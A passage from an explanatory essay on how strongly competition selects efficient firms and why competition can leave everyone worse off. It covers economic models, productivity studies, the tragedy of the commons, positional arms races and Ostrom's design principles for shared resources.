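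| Growth of the better practice (the rest grows 3% a year) | Share after 10 years | Share after 25 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | 1.6% | 3.2% | about 97 |
| 23% a year | 5.6% | 46% | about 26 |

An advantage of five percentage points a year is substantial, yet after 25 years nearly 97 per cent of the industry still uses the old practice. By the time the better practice reaches half the industry, customers and technology will probably have changed so much that it is no longer better. Even at 23 per cent growth the process takes a generation, and few firms could finance such growth for that long from their own profits.

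When a practice sweeps through an industry within a decade, it must be spreading by more than the growth of its first users. Rivals may copy it, new firms may start with it, or outside investors may pay for its users to expand faster than their earnings allow. Imitation can be much quicker than growth. If every firm grew at the same rate, but a twentieth of the capital still using the old practice switched each year, the new practice's share of capital would rise from 1 per cent to half in about 14 years. Anyone who predicts that institutions which resist AI will be displaced needs to estimate how much faster the adopters grow, how long their advantage lasts and how easily others can copy them.

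### Why the firms most likely to last may not maximise profit

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) studied which firms selection favours when earnings are uncertain. In their model, a firm's capital rises with its earnings and falls with its losses and with payouts to its owners. The firm goes bankrupt if its capital reaches zero. A profit-maximising firm maximises the expected total of these payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

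Such a firm keeps some capital as insurance against bad years. But beyond a certain level, an extra pound in reserve is worth less to its owners than a pound paid out. The best policy is to pay nothing until capital reaches that level and then pay out everything above it. The reserve therefore has a fixed upper limit. Each time it reaches that limit, there is some chance that a run of losses will wipe it out before it reaches the limit again. Given unlimited time, such a run is certain to come, and the firm will fail.

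A more cautious firm has a chance of lasting for ever. Suppose it earns m a year on average, with variance s, starts with capital y and pays out a constant w that is less than m. Its probability of never going bankrupt is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

If a firm has capital of 100 and average annual earnings of 10, with a variance of 400 (a typical deviation of about 20), paying out 8 a year gives it a 63 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Paying out 5 raises the chance to 92 per cent. The money the firm retains tends to build up, so ruining it would take an ever longer run of losses.

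Dutta and Radner argue that firms can hold back some of their profits and still attract investors, because some firms are more productive than others, and the better ones can pay the going rate of return and keep a reserve. This answers an objection Friedman might have raised, that investors would never put money into a firm that holds back their profits. If cautious and profit-maximising firms both keep entering, the cautious survivors accumulate while the maximisers fail, until hardly any firms in the market are maximisers. This result does not hold if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then have no reason to finance anything less profitable.

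The proof covers unlimited time, so a profit-maximising firm with a large reserve might last for centuries before it failed. The payouts its owners could expect were worth more than those of a cautious firm with the same opportunities, so its failure would not show that it had served them badly. A company that has lasted a long time may have paid its shareholders less than it could have.

### How inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones

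Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, removed uncertainty from the problem and let prices respond to what firms produce. In their main model, each firm has one owner and can grow only by reinvesting its earnings. The market selection hypothesis holds among firms that use the same technology and have equally patient owners. A profit maximiser earns a higher return, reinvests it and eventually leaves the others with a negligible share of the capital. If owners differ in patience, one who withdraws more each year can lose to a less efficient rival who withdraws less.

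The hypothesis can fail when firms use different technologies. In Blume and Easley's example, four firms turn the same input into two goods, say cups and saucers, that customers want in nearly fixed proportions.

| | Cups from one unit of input | Saucers from one unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Firm 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Firm 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Firm 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 3 and 4 are inefficient. If 26 per cent of a unit of input went to Firm 1 and the rest to Firm 2, together they would make as many cups as Firm 4 does and 0.76 of a saucer instead of 0.7. A similar mixture beats Firm 3. An efficient economy would use only Firms 1 and 2.

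But suppose Firm 1 has a little too much capital. It makes too many cups, and because few people want a cup without a saucer, the price of cups collapses. Firm 1 loses money while Firm 2 prospers and expands, so in the next period there are too many saucers. If customers are reluctant enough to substitute one good for the other, these swings never die down. Blume and Easley simulated this economy and found that as this reluctance increased, Firm 4 survived alongside the efficient firms, and when it was extreme, only Firms 3 and 4 survived.

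The inefficient firms benefit from making a more even mixture of goods. Suppose a cup sells for 2 in one period and 0.1 in the next, while a saucer sells for 0.1 and then 2. A firm that makes one cup from each unit of capital and reinvests all its revenue doubles in size and then shrinks by nine-tenths, leaving it with 0.2 of its original capital. A firm that makes 0.45 of a cup and 0.45 of a saucer from each unit takes in 0.945 per unit each period and ends with 0.89 of its capital. It produces a tenth less than two specialists sharing the same capital, but it avoids their large losses.

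The problem also affects newcomers. In an economy with only Firms 3 and 4, a newcomer who discovered Firm 1's more efficient method would be driven out, even if they started with a third of all the capital. But if Firms 1 and 2 merged, the combined firm could balance its output and the inefficient firms would disappear.

These results depend on strong assumptions. For Firms 3 and 4 to take over completely, customers must be so set in their habits that a 10 per cent change in relative prices alters the proportions they buy by little more than 1 per cent. Owners must also be unable to lend to other firms or invest in them. The example disproves the general claim that selection must favour efficiency, but it doesn't show that inefficient firms often win.

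### Do accurate investors win?

If people can invest in any firm and all of them predict prices correctly, they will never finance an inefficient one. Selection then doesn't explain why firms are efficient, because inefficient ones never get started. If some investors are wrong about which firms will do well, they may keep inefficient firms in business by continuing to fund them. Whether those firms survive depends on whether the mistaken investors go broke.

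In a complete market, people can trade a claim on every possible future event. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley, in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), showed that when investors in such a market are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. The proofs assume a limited number of investors and an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. Under those conditions, an investor's taste for risk doesn't affect whether he survives.

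Ann and Ben bet on a fair coin. Ann knows it is fair, but Ben believes it lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Before each toss, each of them divides all their wealth between claims that pay out on heads and claims that pay out on tails, in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. A head multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Ann's by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and a tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. One head and one tail together reduce his relative wealth to 84 per cent of what it was. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, it is about one six-thousandth of its starting value. Ben willingly accepted having less wealth after tails because he thought tails unlikely, but they came up more often than he expected.

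If Ann spent part of her wealth between tosses and Ben saved all of his, he could make up the lost ground. After each toss, he would need to keep about 9 per cent more of his wealth than she kept of hers. This is why the theorem requires equal patience.

In *incomplete* markets, Ann may have no way to bet directly against Ben's mistake. Blume and Easley's survey describes how optimistic investors like Ben can then bid up the price of an asset so far that an accurate investor like Ann expects a poor return from saving. She spends more now and saves less, while the optimists keep saving, so her share of the wealth shrinks over time. She has made no error, but the choices that suit her best don't preserve her wealth.

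Later work has distinguished the survival of accurate investors from the accuracy of prices. Leonid Kogan and colleagues found in 2006 that mistaken traders can lose all their wealth and still distort prices permanently. In *Market selection in large economies* (2019), Massari found the opposite case, in which the accurate traders lose everything but prices become accurate anyway. The market is complete, but it has infinitely many traders, who bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders always know what is in the urn. Each unskilled trader sticks to one guess about the chance of red, and together their guesses cover every possible value.

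The share of red balls eventually settles close to some number, which a few unskilled traders guessed at the start. Together, the unskilled traders' beliefs imply the correct odds because their errors balance out. If they are not too averse to risk, they also save more than the skilled traders, since each expects an unusually high return if the draws go the way he predicts. In the long run the unskilled traders hold almost all the wealth, and most of it belongs to those who guessed correctly. These winners were lucky, like the last of Borel's coin-tossers, but anyone who judged them by their wealth would think they were the best forecasters in the market.

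## How strongly do real markets select?

If competition removed inefficient firms quickly, the survivors in an industry would be about equally productive. Economists needed records for individual factories to check this. Baily, Hulten and Campbell noted in *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants* (1992) that much of the older analysis assumed an industry's plants were identical.

Plants in the same industry are far from equally productive. Economists usually compare them by *total factor productivity*, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in the average US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. These industries are narrowly defined; Syverson's *The Sources and Consequences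 of Productivity Differences* (2012) gives the making of saw blades as an example. The American gap is small by international standards. Syverson cites ratios of more than 5 to 1 for China and India, and surveys of firms in Latin America and the Caribbean show a ratio of almost 7 to 1.

The gap has not closed either. *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024) updates official figures for 86 American manufacturing industries. The figures compare a less extreme pair of plants, one a quarter of the way down from the top and the other a quarter of the way up from the bottom. In the average industry, the ratio of their total factor productivity rose from about 1.6 in 1987 to 1.7 in 2021, and the ratio of their output per hour worked rose from about 2.3 to 2.6.

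Some of this gap comes from inputs that are poorly measured. Total factor productivity is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so if the records count only the number of workers, a plant with a more skilled workforce will look more efficient. Individual plants also change rank more than the steady gap suggests. Syverson reports that 60 to 80 per cent of a plant's lead or shortfall (measured in logarithms) typically remains a year later. At 70 per cent, half of it disappears in about two years and five-sixths in five. Part of that fading must be measurement error, so true leads probably last longer. But a plant whose advantage halves every two or three years has little time to take customers from its rivals.

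More productive businesses are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry that economists have studied. The wide productivity gap that remains between businesses suggests that this selection is too slow, or too often interrupted, to close it.

A wide productivity gap between firms may also be a sign of the variation that selection needs. *Productivity Dispersion, Entry, and Growth in U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, by Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, builds on the idea that an innovation first attracts new firms, which try different ways of using it. Productivity varies more between firms while they experiment, and then a shakeout removes the failures. To tell a shakeout from stagnation, we need to know whether the more productive firms are growing relative to the others.

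### Splitting up an industry's growth

An industry can become more productive because its firms improve, because better firms take a larger share of the work, or because better firms enter and worse ones close. Economists calculate how much each of these contributes. Suppose an industry starts a period with firms A, B and C, and by the end C has closed and D has opened.

| Firm | Share of workers, start | Output per worker, start | Share of workers, end | Output per worker, end |
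|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| B | 40% | 80 | 40% | 85 |
| C | 20% | 60 | closed | closed |
| D | not yet open | not yet open | 10% | 90 |

Average output per worker rose by 9, from 84 (0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 60) to 93.

- B's improvement contributes its share of workers times its gain, 0.4 × 5 = 2.
- A's expansion contributes the extra share times A's lead over the starting average, 0.1 × (100 − 84) = 1.6.
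- D's entry contributes 0.1 × (90 − 84) = 0.6.
- C's closure contributes 0.2 × (84 − 60) = 4.8.

Selection therefore accounts for 7 of the 9, although only one firm got better at its work. (If a firm improves and expands at the same time, the calculation has another term, which economists assign in different ways.) The split doesn't show what caused the gains. B may have improved by copying A, or because A was about to take its customers, but either way the gain counts as improvement within a firm.

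According to Syverson, research of this kind finds that the movement of activity towards more productive businesses, including through entry and exit, plays a substantial role. In American retailing, for example, *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2018) reports that single-shop firms' share of sales and employment fell from a half in 1977 to a third in 2007, almost entirely because large national chains grew. The chains were about 35 per cent more productive. Yet a fall of that size over thirty years means that other retailers outgrew the single-shop firms by only about 2.3 per cent a year.

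Many of the least productive shops stay open, but counting surviving businesses can make selection look weaker than it is if the inefficient ones have few workers. In *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion*, Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2025) found that the productivity gap between the bottom and the middle of American retailing grew from 1987 to 2017. When they weighted stores by employment, dispersion in the middle of the distribution was lower to begin with and fell over time, which is consistent with a growing share of retail work taking place in similar chain stores.

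### Efficiency or profit?

Most of these studies measure output by revenue, because factories rarely report how many units they make. Revenue figures alone can't separate a plant's efficiency from its ability to charge more. Suppose two concrete plants use the same inputs, which cost each of them 95. The first makes 100 loads and sells them at 1.00 each. The second makes only 90, but its nearest rival is an hour away, so it can charge 1.20 and take in 108. The second plant looks more productive by revenue, even though it is less efficient. It is also more likely to survive a bad year, because it earns a profit of 13 while the first earns 5.

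Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, examined industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Plants with high physical productivity tended to charge less, while plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Earlier studies had therefore confused the effects of technical efficiency and demand on a plant's survival, and had understated both. Survival is an unreliable test of efficiency because markets select on profit, which can come from captive customers as well as from efficiency.

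### American firms respond less than they did

Decker and colleagues studied how strongly a plant's productivity affects its later growth and survival. Using about two million annual observations of American manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010, they compared plants one standard deviation above their industry's average productivity with average plants. The more productive plants produced roughly 45 to 50 per cent more from the same inputs. The table shows how much faster their employment grew over the following year, in percentage points, with a closure counted as a fall to zero employment. Young firms are those less than five years old.

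| Plants belonging to | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young high-tech firms | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| Older high-tech firms | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other young firms | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other older firms | just over 5 | just over 5 | about half a point less |

For plants of older firms outside high technology, a very large lead in productivity added about five percentage points to growth. In the replicator example, a better practice with that growth advantage took about 97 years to spread from 1 per cent of an industry to half. Selection was much stronger among young high-tech firms, but it weakened by nearly half after the 1990s. Low-productivity plants also became more likely to survive. This is evidence against the view that the recent widening of the productivity gap was the start of a shakeout, at least up to 2010.

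Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objected that the years after 2000 include the great recession of 2008–09, while the earlier decades had nothing like it. Decker and colleagues had tried to allow for this by controlling for changes in each state's unemployment, and their estimates refer to a neutral point in the business cycle, but such controls may not capture everything a financial crisis does to firms. Still, the fall in job reallocation, the rate at which businesses create and destroy jobs, has outlasted the recession. In *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*, Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024) put job reallocation at 33.3 per cent of employment a year in the 1980s and 27.3 per cent from 2000 to 2019.

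The loss of productivity is less certain than the weaker response itself. In their 2018 paper, Decker and colleagues estimated that the weaker response was holding back productivity in high-tech manufacturing by as much as 2 per cent a year by 2010, but they warned that the figure depends on fitting a smooth curve whose ends are unreliable. In the version published in 2020, they describe the evidence for a drag on the whole economy's productivity as only suggestive.

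Cooper and colleagues also studied why the response had weakened. They first measured closures again. In the 1980s, a factory that earned twice the revenue expected from its inputs was about 5.6 percentage points less likely to close in a given year than one that earned the expected amount. In the 2000s, the difference was about 4.1 points. They then built a model of factories' decisions about hiring, firing and closing, and tested four possible causes against the data. Higher costs of changing the number of employees explained most of the decline, and market power explained very little. But they inferred these costs from how factories behaved, so their results don't show which law, contract or habit raised them.

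### Profitable practices that firms did not use

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, tested whether firms that look badly run have in fact chosen the practices that suit their circumstances. A defender of market selection could argue that they have, and that competition therefore has nothing to correct. The researchers gave free management consulting to a randomly chosen set of plants at large textile firms in India and compared them with a control group. The published version reports that the new practices raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants.

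The consultants were assigned at random, so differences in the firms' circumstances can't easily explain the result. The firms had been missing a profitable opportunity, and the researchers concluded that the main reason was a lack of information. Many managers didn't know that the practices existed or what they could achieve.

These firms had survived competition because their better-run rivals could not easily expand. The 2011 version attributes the firms' survival to limits on entry and growth, and the published one stresses limits on managers' time. An owner who can supervise only a few factories can't take over an industry, however well he runs them. The study covered only 17 firms, all in one trade, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, so the 17 per cent is a poor guide to what consultants would achieve elsewhere.

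Firms in richer countries neglect useful practices too. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American factories and found that differences in management account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. Competition was one of four influences on how well factories were managed. But 40 per cent of the variation in practices was between factories of the same firm. If a firm doesn't copy the practices of its own best factory, we shouldn't expect its competitors to copy them quickly.

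These results give a rough way to judge claims that competition will force firms to adopt AI. Suppose an AI system raised a factory's productivity by 17 per cent, as consulting did in India. If American firms responded as they did in the 2000s, an older high-tech firm's plant would grow about 1.2 percentage points faster each year, and a young firm's about 3.5 points faster. Unless rivals copied the system, it would take many decades to spread through an industry at those growth rates.

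None of these studies compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, and a simple comparison would mislead. Firms that were already productive and growing may be the ones most able to buy new systems, so AI may not be the cause of their later success. The Indian experiment avoided this problem by assigning the help at random.

### Fast and slow markets

Selection is fastest where newcomers can start cheaply, customers can leave easily and investors soon stop paying for losses. In the American figures, young high-tech firms in the 1990s came closest to these conditions. Investors who want quick returns will close a failing firm sooner, but impatience can also slow selection, because managers in a hurry for profit will hesitate to pay for hiring that brings returns only later. Cooper and colleagues tested whether greater impatience explained the weaker response and found that it could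 not do so by itself.

Distance protects inefficient firms. Ice is costly to transport, so an inefficient ice plant can keep nearby customers. Laws can also protect such firms by keeping out rivals or making it expensive to dismiss staff. Cooper and colleagues cite a comparison of nine European countries by Bartelsman, Lopez-Garcia and Presidente, who concluded that market power and employment protection explain why businesses respond differently to productivity in different countries.

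Public agencies and universities face even weaker selection. Taxpayers cannot switch to a competing tax office, and a legislature may respond to the office's failures by increasing its budget. Most students choose a university once, largely by reputation, and an endowment or a state grant can keep it open through years of poor teaching. Few of these institutions close, and the successful ones rarely expand enough to displace the rest.

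## Why does competition sometimes leave every competitor worse off?

Competition can harm people even when it puts no one out of business. Herders who share a pasture may all keep their herds for life and still earn much less than they could have from the same grass. The Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd described this problem in lectures he published in 1833. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* quotes him asking why the cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and the ground so much barer than the enclosed fields beside it.

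Lloyd compared adding cattle to a private field with adding them to a common. A farmer who puts more cattle into his own full field gains nothing, since they eat what his other cattle would have eaten. On a common they also take food from everyone else's cattle, so only a small part of the loss falls on their owner. Lloyd wrote that each kind of pasture has a "point of saturation" at which a prudent man stops adding animals, but that this point differs between the two. His real subject was population. Thomas Malthus had urged people to have fewer children through moral restraint. According to the HET Website, which covers the history of economic thought, Lloyd considered such appeals foolhardy because people decided whether to have children partly by rational calculation.

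### Five herders and one pasture

Suppose five herders share a pasture on which each animal is worth 120 minus the total number of animals. A herder who keeps h animals while the others keep O between them earns

h × (120 − O − h)

This is largest when h is half of 120 − O. If each of the other four keeps 20 animals, O is 80 and his best herd is also 20. So when all five keep 20, none can gain by changing his herd alone. The pasture then holds 100 animals worth 20 each, so each herder earns 400.

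If the herders decided together, they would keep 60 animals in total, the number N that maximizes N × (120 − N). Each would keep 12 animals worth 60 apiece and earn 720.

That agreement is hard to keep. A herder who adds a thirteenth animal lowers the value of every animal on the pasture from 60 to 59. He earns 767, a gain of 47, while the other four lose 12 each, or 48 in all. He earns the most, 1,296, by keeping 36 animals, which leaves the others with 432 each. Any one of those four could then raise his income to 576 by doubling his herd to 24.

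One herder's restraint does very little. Suppose he keeps 12 animals whatever the others do, and each of them adjusts his herd to the size that earns him the most, about 22 animals. He has given up eight animals, but the total has fallen only from 100 to about 98. He earns about 259 and each of the others about 467. *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) quotes a 1919 report on Alaskan salmon in which two American government biologists described the same difficulty. If a cannery owner left some fish to spawn, they wrote, his competitors would "thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever he had spared.

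More herders make the result worse, because each bears a smaller share of the loss he causes. With n herders deciding separately, each keeps 120/(n + 1) animals.

| Herders | Animals each | Total animals | Worth of each animal | Combined earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 |
| 119 | 1 | 119 | 1 | 119 |

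Two herders waste a ninth of what the pasture could earn, and eleven waste more than two-thirds. As the number of herders grows, the combined herd approaches 120 animals, the size at which an animal is worth nothing.

### Why fishermen are not rich

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon found that open fisheries tend towards this last result. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), he argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation was a sign that the sea yields no *economic rent*, the surplus left after paying all the costs of fishing.

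An owner of a fishing ground would stop adding boats once the extra fish no longer paid for the extra boat. But when anyone may fish, a newcomer joins whenever a typical boat earns more than it costs, even if other boats would otherwise have caught most of his fish. Boats keep arriving until the average boat just breaks even. Gordon thought this was why fishermen are not wealthy even though the sea is rich. His result is exact only if all fishermen are alike. Karpoff notes that when they differ, some of the surplus over costs remains.

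The loss that Gordon described can consume nearly all of a fishery's value even if the fish stock never collapses. Fish become more costly to catch as they become scarcer, so new boats may stop coming while a large stock remains. Society still loses the fuel, timber and labour that went into boats it didn't need. Some stocks do collapse, as North Atlantic cod did.

### Hardin's remedy

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin named this problem in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a shared pasture. The herdsman receives nearly all of the gain but bears only a fraction of the damage, so he adds the animal. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", because every herdsman has the same reason to keep adding animals.

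This arithmetic leaves out the stopping point that Lloyd had included. Hardin kept the gain at +1 however crowded the pasture became, which is why he could write that each man must increase his herd "without limit". In the five-herder example, an extra animal is worth less as the pasture fills, so the herders stop at 100. To predict ruin, we would need to know something more about the grass, such as that it doesn't grow back after heavy grazing.

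Hardin's main concern, like Lloyd's, was population, and he wanted society to end what he called the freedom to breed. The comparison with cattle is poor because a herder sells his extra cow and keeps the money, whereas parents have to pay for an extra child, as John Tierney objected in a criticism that Karpoff cites. Hardin would have replied that a welfare state shifts much of the cost to others, but parents who pay only part of the cost still don't make a profit.

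Hardin's argument about conscience is more useful. If the public is asked to have fewer children, some people will respond more than others. Those who ignore the appeal will have more children and, if the children take after their parents by birth or upbringing, the next generation will contain more people who ignore it. He thought the same would happen wherever people are asked, as a matter of conscience, to hold back from exploiting a commons. This is selection in the sense used here, and the same conditions apply. Scruples will disappear among herders only if the scrupulous ones give up, fail or raise unscrupulous heirs.

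Hardin therefore preferred "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. His examples included taxes and parking meters, and he complained that Leominster, Massachusetts, covered its meters at Christmas, making parking free when spaces were scarcest.

A charge would also work on the pasture. If every herder keeps 12 animals, each animal costs the other four herders a total of 48. If the herders set a charge of 48 per animal, keeping 12 becomes the best choice for each of them. If they then share the proceeds equally, each ends up with 720.

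Karpoff attributes the problem to *non-exclusive* rights, meaning that no user can keep the others out. He thinks Hardin blamed the wrong thing, because neither individual freedom nor population pressure is enough to cause the problem. His example is the zone extending 200 miles from the coast that the United States claimed in 1976. Its supporters expected fish stocks to recover once foreign fleets had to leave, but overfishing continued because most of the fisheries were still open to any American with a boat.

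### Hockey helmets and races for rank

In 1969, after an opponent's stick fractured Ted Green's skull, a professional hockey player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Thomas Schelling discussed this remark in a 1973 paper on hockey helmets.

The economist Robert Frank used the case in *The Darwin Economy* (2011) to explain what happens when rewards depend on rank. A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, but this helps him only by giving him an edge over his opponents. Suppose that taking his helmet off against a helmeted rival gains him 3 points and loses the rival 3, and that the added risk of injury is as bad for him as losing 2 points. He ends up 1 point ahead. His rival then does better to take his own helmet off, because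 he would lose 2 points to the risk instead of 3 to the disadvantage. Neither player now has an edge, and each is 2 points worse off than when both wore helmets. Frank found the same pattern in the antlers of bull elk, which help a bull defeat other bulls but make it harder for him to escape from wolves among trees. If every bull's antlers were half the size, the same bulls would win and all of them could escape more easily.

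This is a *positional arms race*, in which spending raises a party's rank only by lowering a rival's and so cancels out when everyone does it. It is a social dilemma, like the pasture, but it calls for a different remedy. Sixty animals on the pasture are much better than none, so the herders need to find the right number and share it out, whether through quotas, a charge, or giving the land to one owner, who would bear all the harm from overgrazing. The league as a whole gains nothing from any bareheaded player, so it has no such number to find. Ownership wouldn't help either, because nobody can create a second first place. The players need a rule that binds every contestant equally, and they may all welcome it, since it leaves their ranking much as it was.

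The history of helmets only partly fits Frank's account. When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, most players already wore them. If playing without a helmet had been a large advantage, helmets should not have spread so far without a rule. *Newsweek* had also mentioned vanity and the fear of ridicule as reasons for not wearing one. Ridicule fades once enough players wear helmets, so a rule might be needed only to start the change, whereas a real advantage would keep tempting players to go without them.

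Frank applied his argument to spending on houses, clothes and celebrations, and recommended a steeply progressive tax on consumption. A tax suits these cases better than a ban because a larger house gives a family more room as well as higher rank among its neighbours. The right tax rate depends on how much of the spending is about rank, which is hard to measure.

Limiting the total use of a shared resource can itself start a race. When regulators capped Alaska's total halibut catch but let any boat compete for a share, owners bought faster boats and more gear to get to the fish first. By the early 1990s, the season in most areas had shrunk to two or three openings of about a day each. The cap protected the stock, but owners were still wasting money on the race. In 1995 the government gave boat owners individual, tradable shares of the catch, and the season lengthened to about eight months.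 Exclusive rights could end this race because the catch could be divided among owners, which isn't possible when competitors are all trying to be first.

### Does competition sacrifice everything it doesn't reward?

The best-known popular account of the general pattern is "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 blog essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Its title refers to the god who devours people in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Alexander describes people competing for one thing when someone finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Everyone ends up with about the same rank as before, but without what they gave up. Alexander wrote that this continues until there is nothing left to trade away.

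The mechanism is real, but the last step depends on two further conditions. Giving up the value has to bring an advantage, and often it doesn't. An honest shopkeeper may attract more customers than a dishonest one. The advantage also has to be large. Selection acts slowly on small advantages, as in the replicator equation, so owners can keep slightly disadvantageous habits for a long time. Imitation can be faster, but people thinking of copying a rival can see what they would give up and may decide against it.

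Competitors can also stop gaining from further sacrifice well before they have lost everything. The five herders each lose 320 by competing, but keep 400. More than a hundred herders would be needed to destroy nearly all the pasture's value, so Alexander's bleak end point is best understood as a limit that competition approaches when anyone can enter and nobody can make rules.

Alexander accepted much of this. He listed four things that hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits, competitors' need to please the people they depend on, and coordination. He feared that technology would weaken the first three. His essay offers examples but no measurements, and the examples include both depleted resources and races for rank, which need different remedies. The essay still supports a claim about the direction in which competition pushes. To judge how far it will push in a given case,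 we need to know how many rivals there are, how much each gains by giving something up, and whether they can agree on a rule.

### Villages that kept their pastures

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who had agreed on such rules. She replied to Hardin that he had described *open access*, where anyone may take what they like. Many shared resources belong to a definite group that can exclude outsiders and limit what its own members take.

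Others had already complained about the confusion. *What Happens When Common Property Becomes Uncommon?* traces the term "common property" to pasture on large estates in England, Scotland and elsewhere in Europe, which only the farmers attached to the estate could use. *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, published in *Choices*, argues that Gordon misapplied the term to a fishery that nobody owned. In the 1970s Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop argued that common-property institutions had managed natural resources usefully since prehistory, and that economists had misunderstood them. Hardin later said that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

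One of the main cases in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people studied by the anthropologist Robert Netting. Its families owned their vegetable gardens, grain fields and hay meadows privately but held the high summer pastures and most of the forest in common. In 1483 the villagers signed articles setting up an association to regulate these shared lands. Under the articles, an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the communal pasture.

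A 1517 rule barred citizens from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. This stopped people from buying cattle in spring, fattening them on the common grass and selling them in autumn. Since winter feed came mainly from private hay meadows, whose area hardly changed, the rule also limited the total herd. It was easy to check because the villagers counted each family's cows as they went up at the start of summer and used the count to divide the season's cheese. A local official fined anyone who exceeded their limit and kept half of the fine, which gave him an incentive to enforce the rule.

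The pastures stayed productive for centuries under rules that the citizens themselves voted on, although the rule did not necessarily produce the best number of cows and nobody in 1517 worked out the equivalent of 60 animals. Netting did not regard shared ownership as a relic, since the same families had long divided up their better land. They shared the land that yielded little per hectare and varied unpredictably from place to place, where a family with one small plot might have had no grass in a bad year.

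Ostrom compared Törbel with other long-lived arrangements, including Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation canals, and with some that had failed. She identified eight *design principles* that the lasting ones shared:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is in keeping with what they contribute.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
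- Monitors who are users themselves, or who answer to the users, watch the resource and people's behaviour.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- Higher authorities let users make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups run local matters within larger bodies.

Because Ostrom drew these principles from cases whose outcomes she knew, they needed testing on other cases. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of the principles and found them well supported. They recommended splitting three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundary of the group from the boundary of the resource. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues looked at combinations of principles in 69 irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. Rules that fitted local conditions,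 and a fair relation between what people put in and took out, mattered for success in all three. Other principles varied in importance, with clear membership mattering more for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring for those that stay in place, such as forests.

These reviews are better evidence that the principles accompany success than that adopting them produces it. Researchers chose which places to write about, and reviewers often had to judge from incomplete descriptions whether a principle was present. Villagers who already trust one another may also find it easier both to hold meetings and to protect their forest. The eight principles also don't mention leaders. Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo studied 130 fisheries that users and governments managed together, and reported in 2011 that strong local leadership contributed most to success.

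### What the successes relied on

Törbel's villagers had several advantages that people in other social dilemmas may lack. There were few of them, and they expected to remain neighbors for life. Nobody could hide a cow on the mountainside. The pasture and farming methods changed so slowly that a rule made in 1517 still made sense generations later. The official who imposed the fines lived in the village and understood how the pasture was used.

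Some larger groups have managed without the first advantage by dividing into smaller ones. Around Valencia, thousands of farmers share river water through a system of canals. The farmers on each canal choose their own officials, who also serve as a water court that meets outside the cathedral on Thursdays and settles disputes on the spot. But these farmers can still see who is opening a gate out of turn, and the court can still fine him within days.

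In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues warned that such arrangements might not work for global resources, which involve far more people, who have less in common, and where conditions change faster than people can learn from experience. A treaty also generally binds only the states that consent to it, so a country that gains from the present situation can hold out. And because there is only one atmosphere, countries can't copy a rule for it that has worked better elsewhere, as a village can copy a grazing rule from the next valley.

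## Why do organisations copy each other and keep inferior practices?

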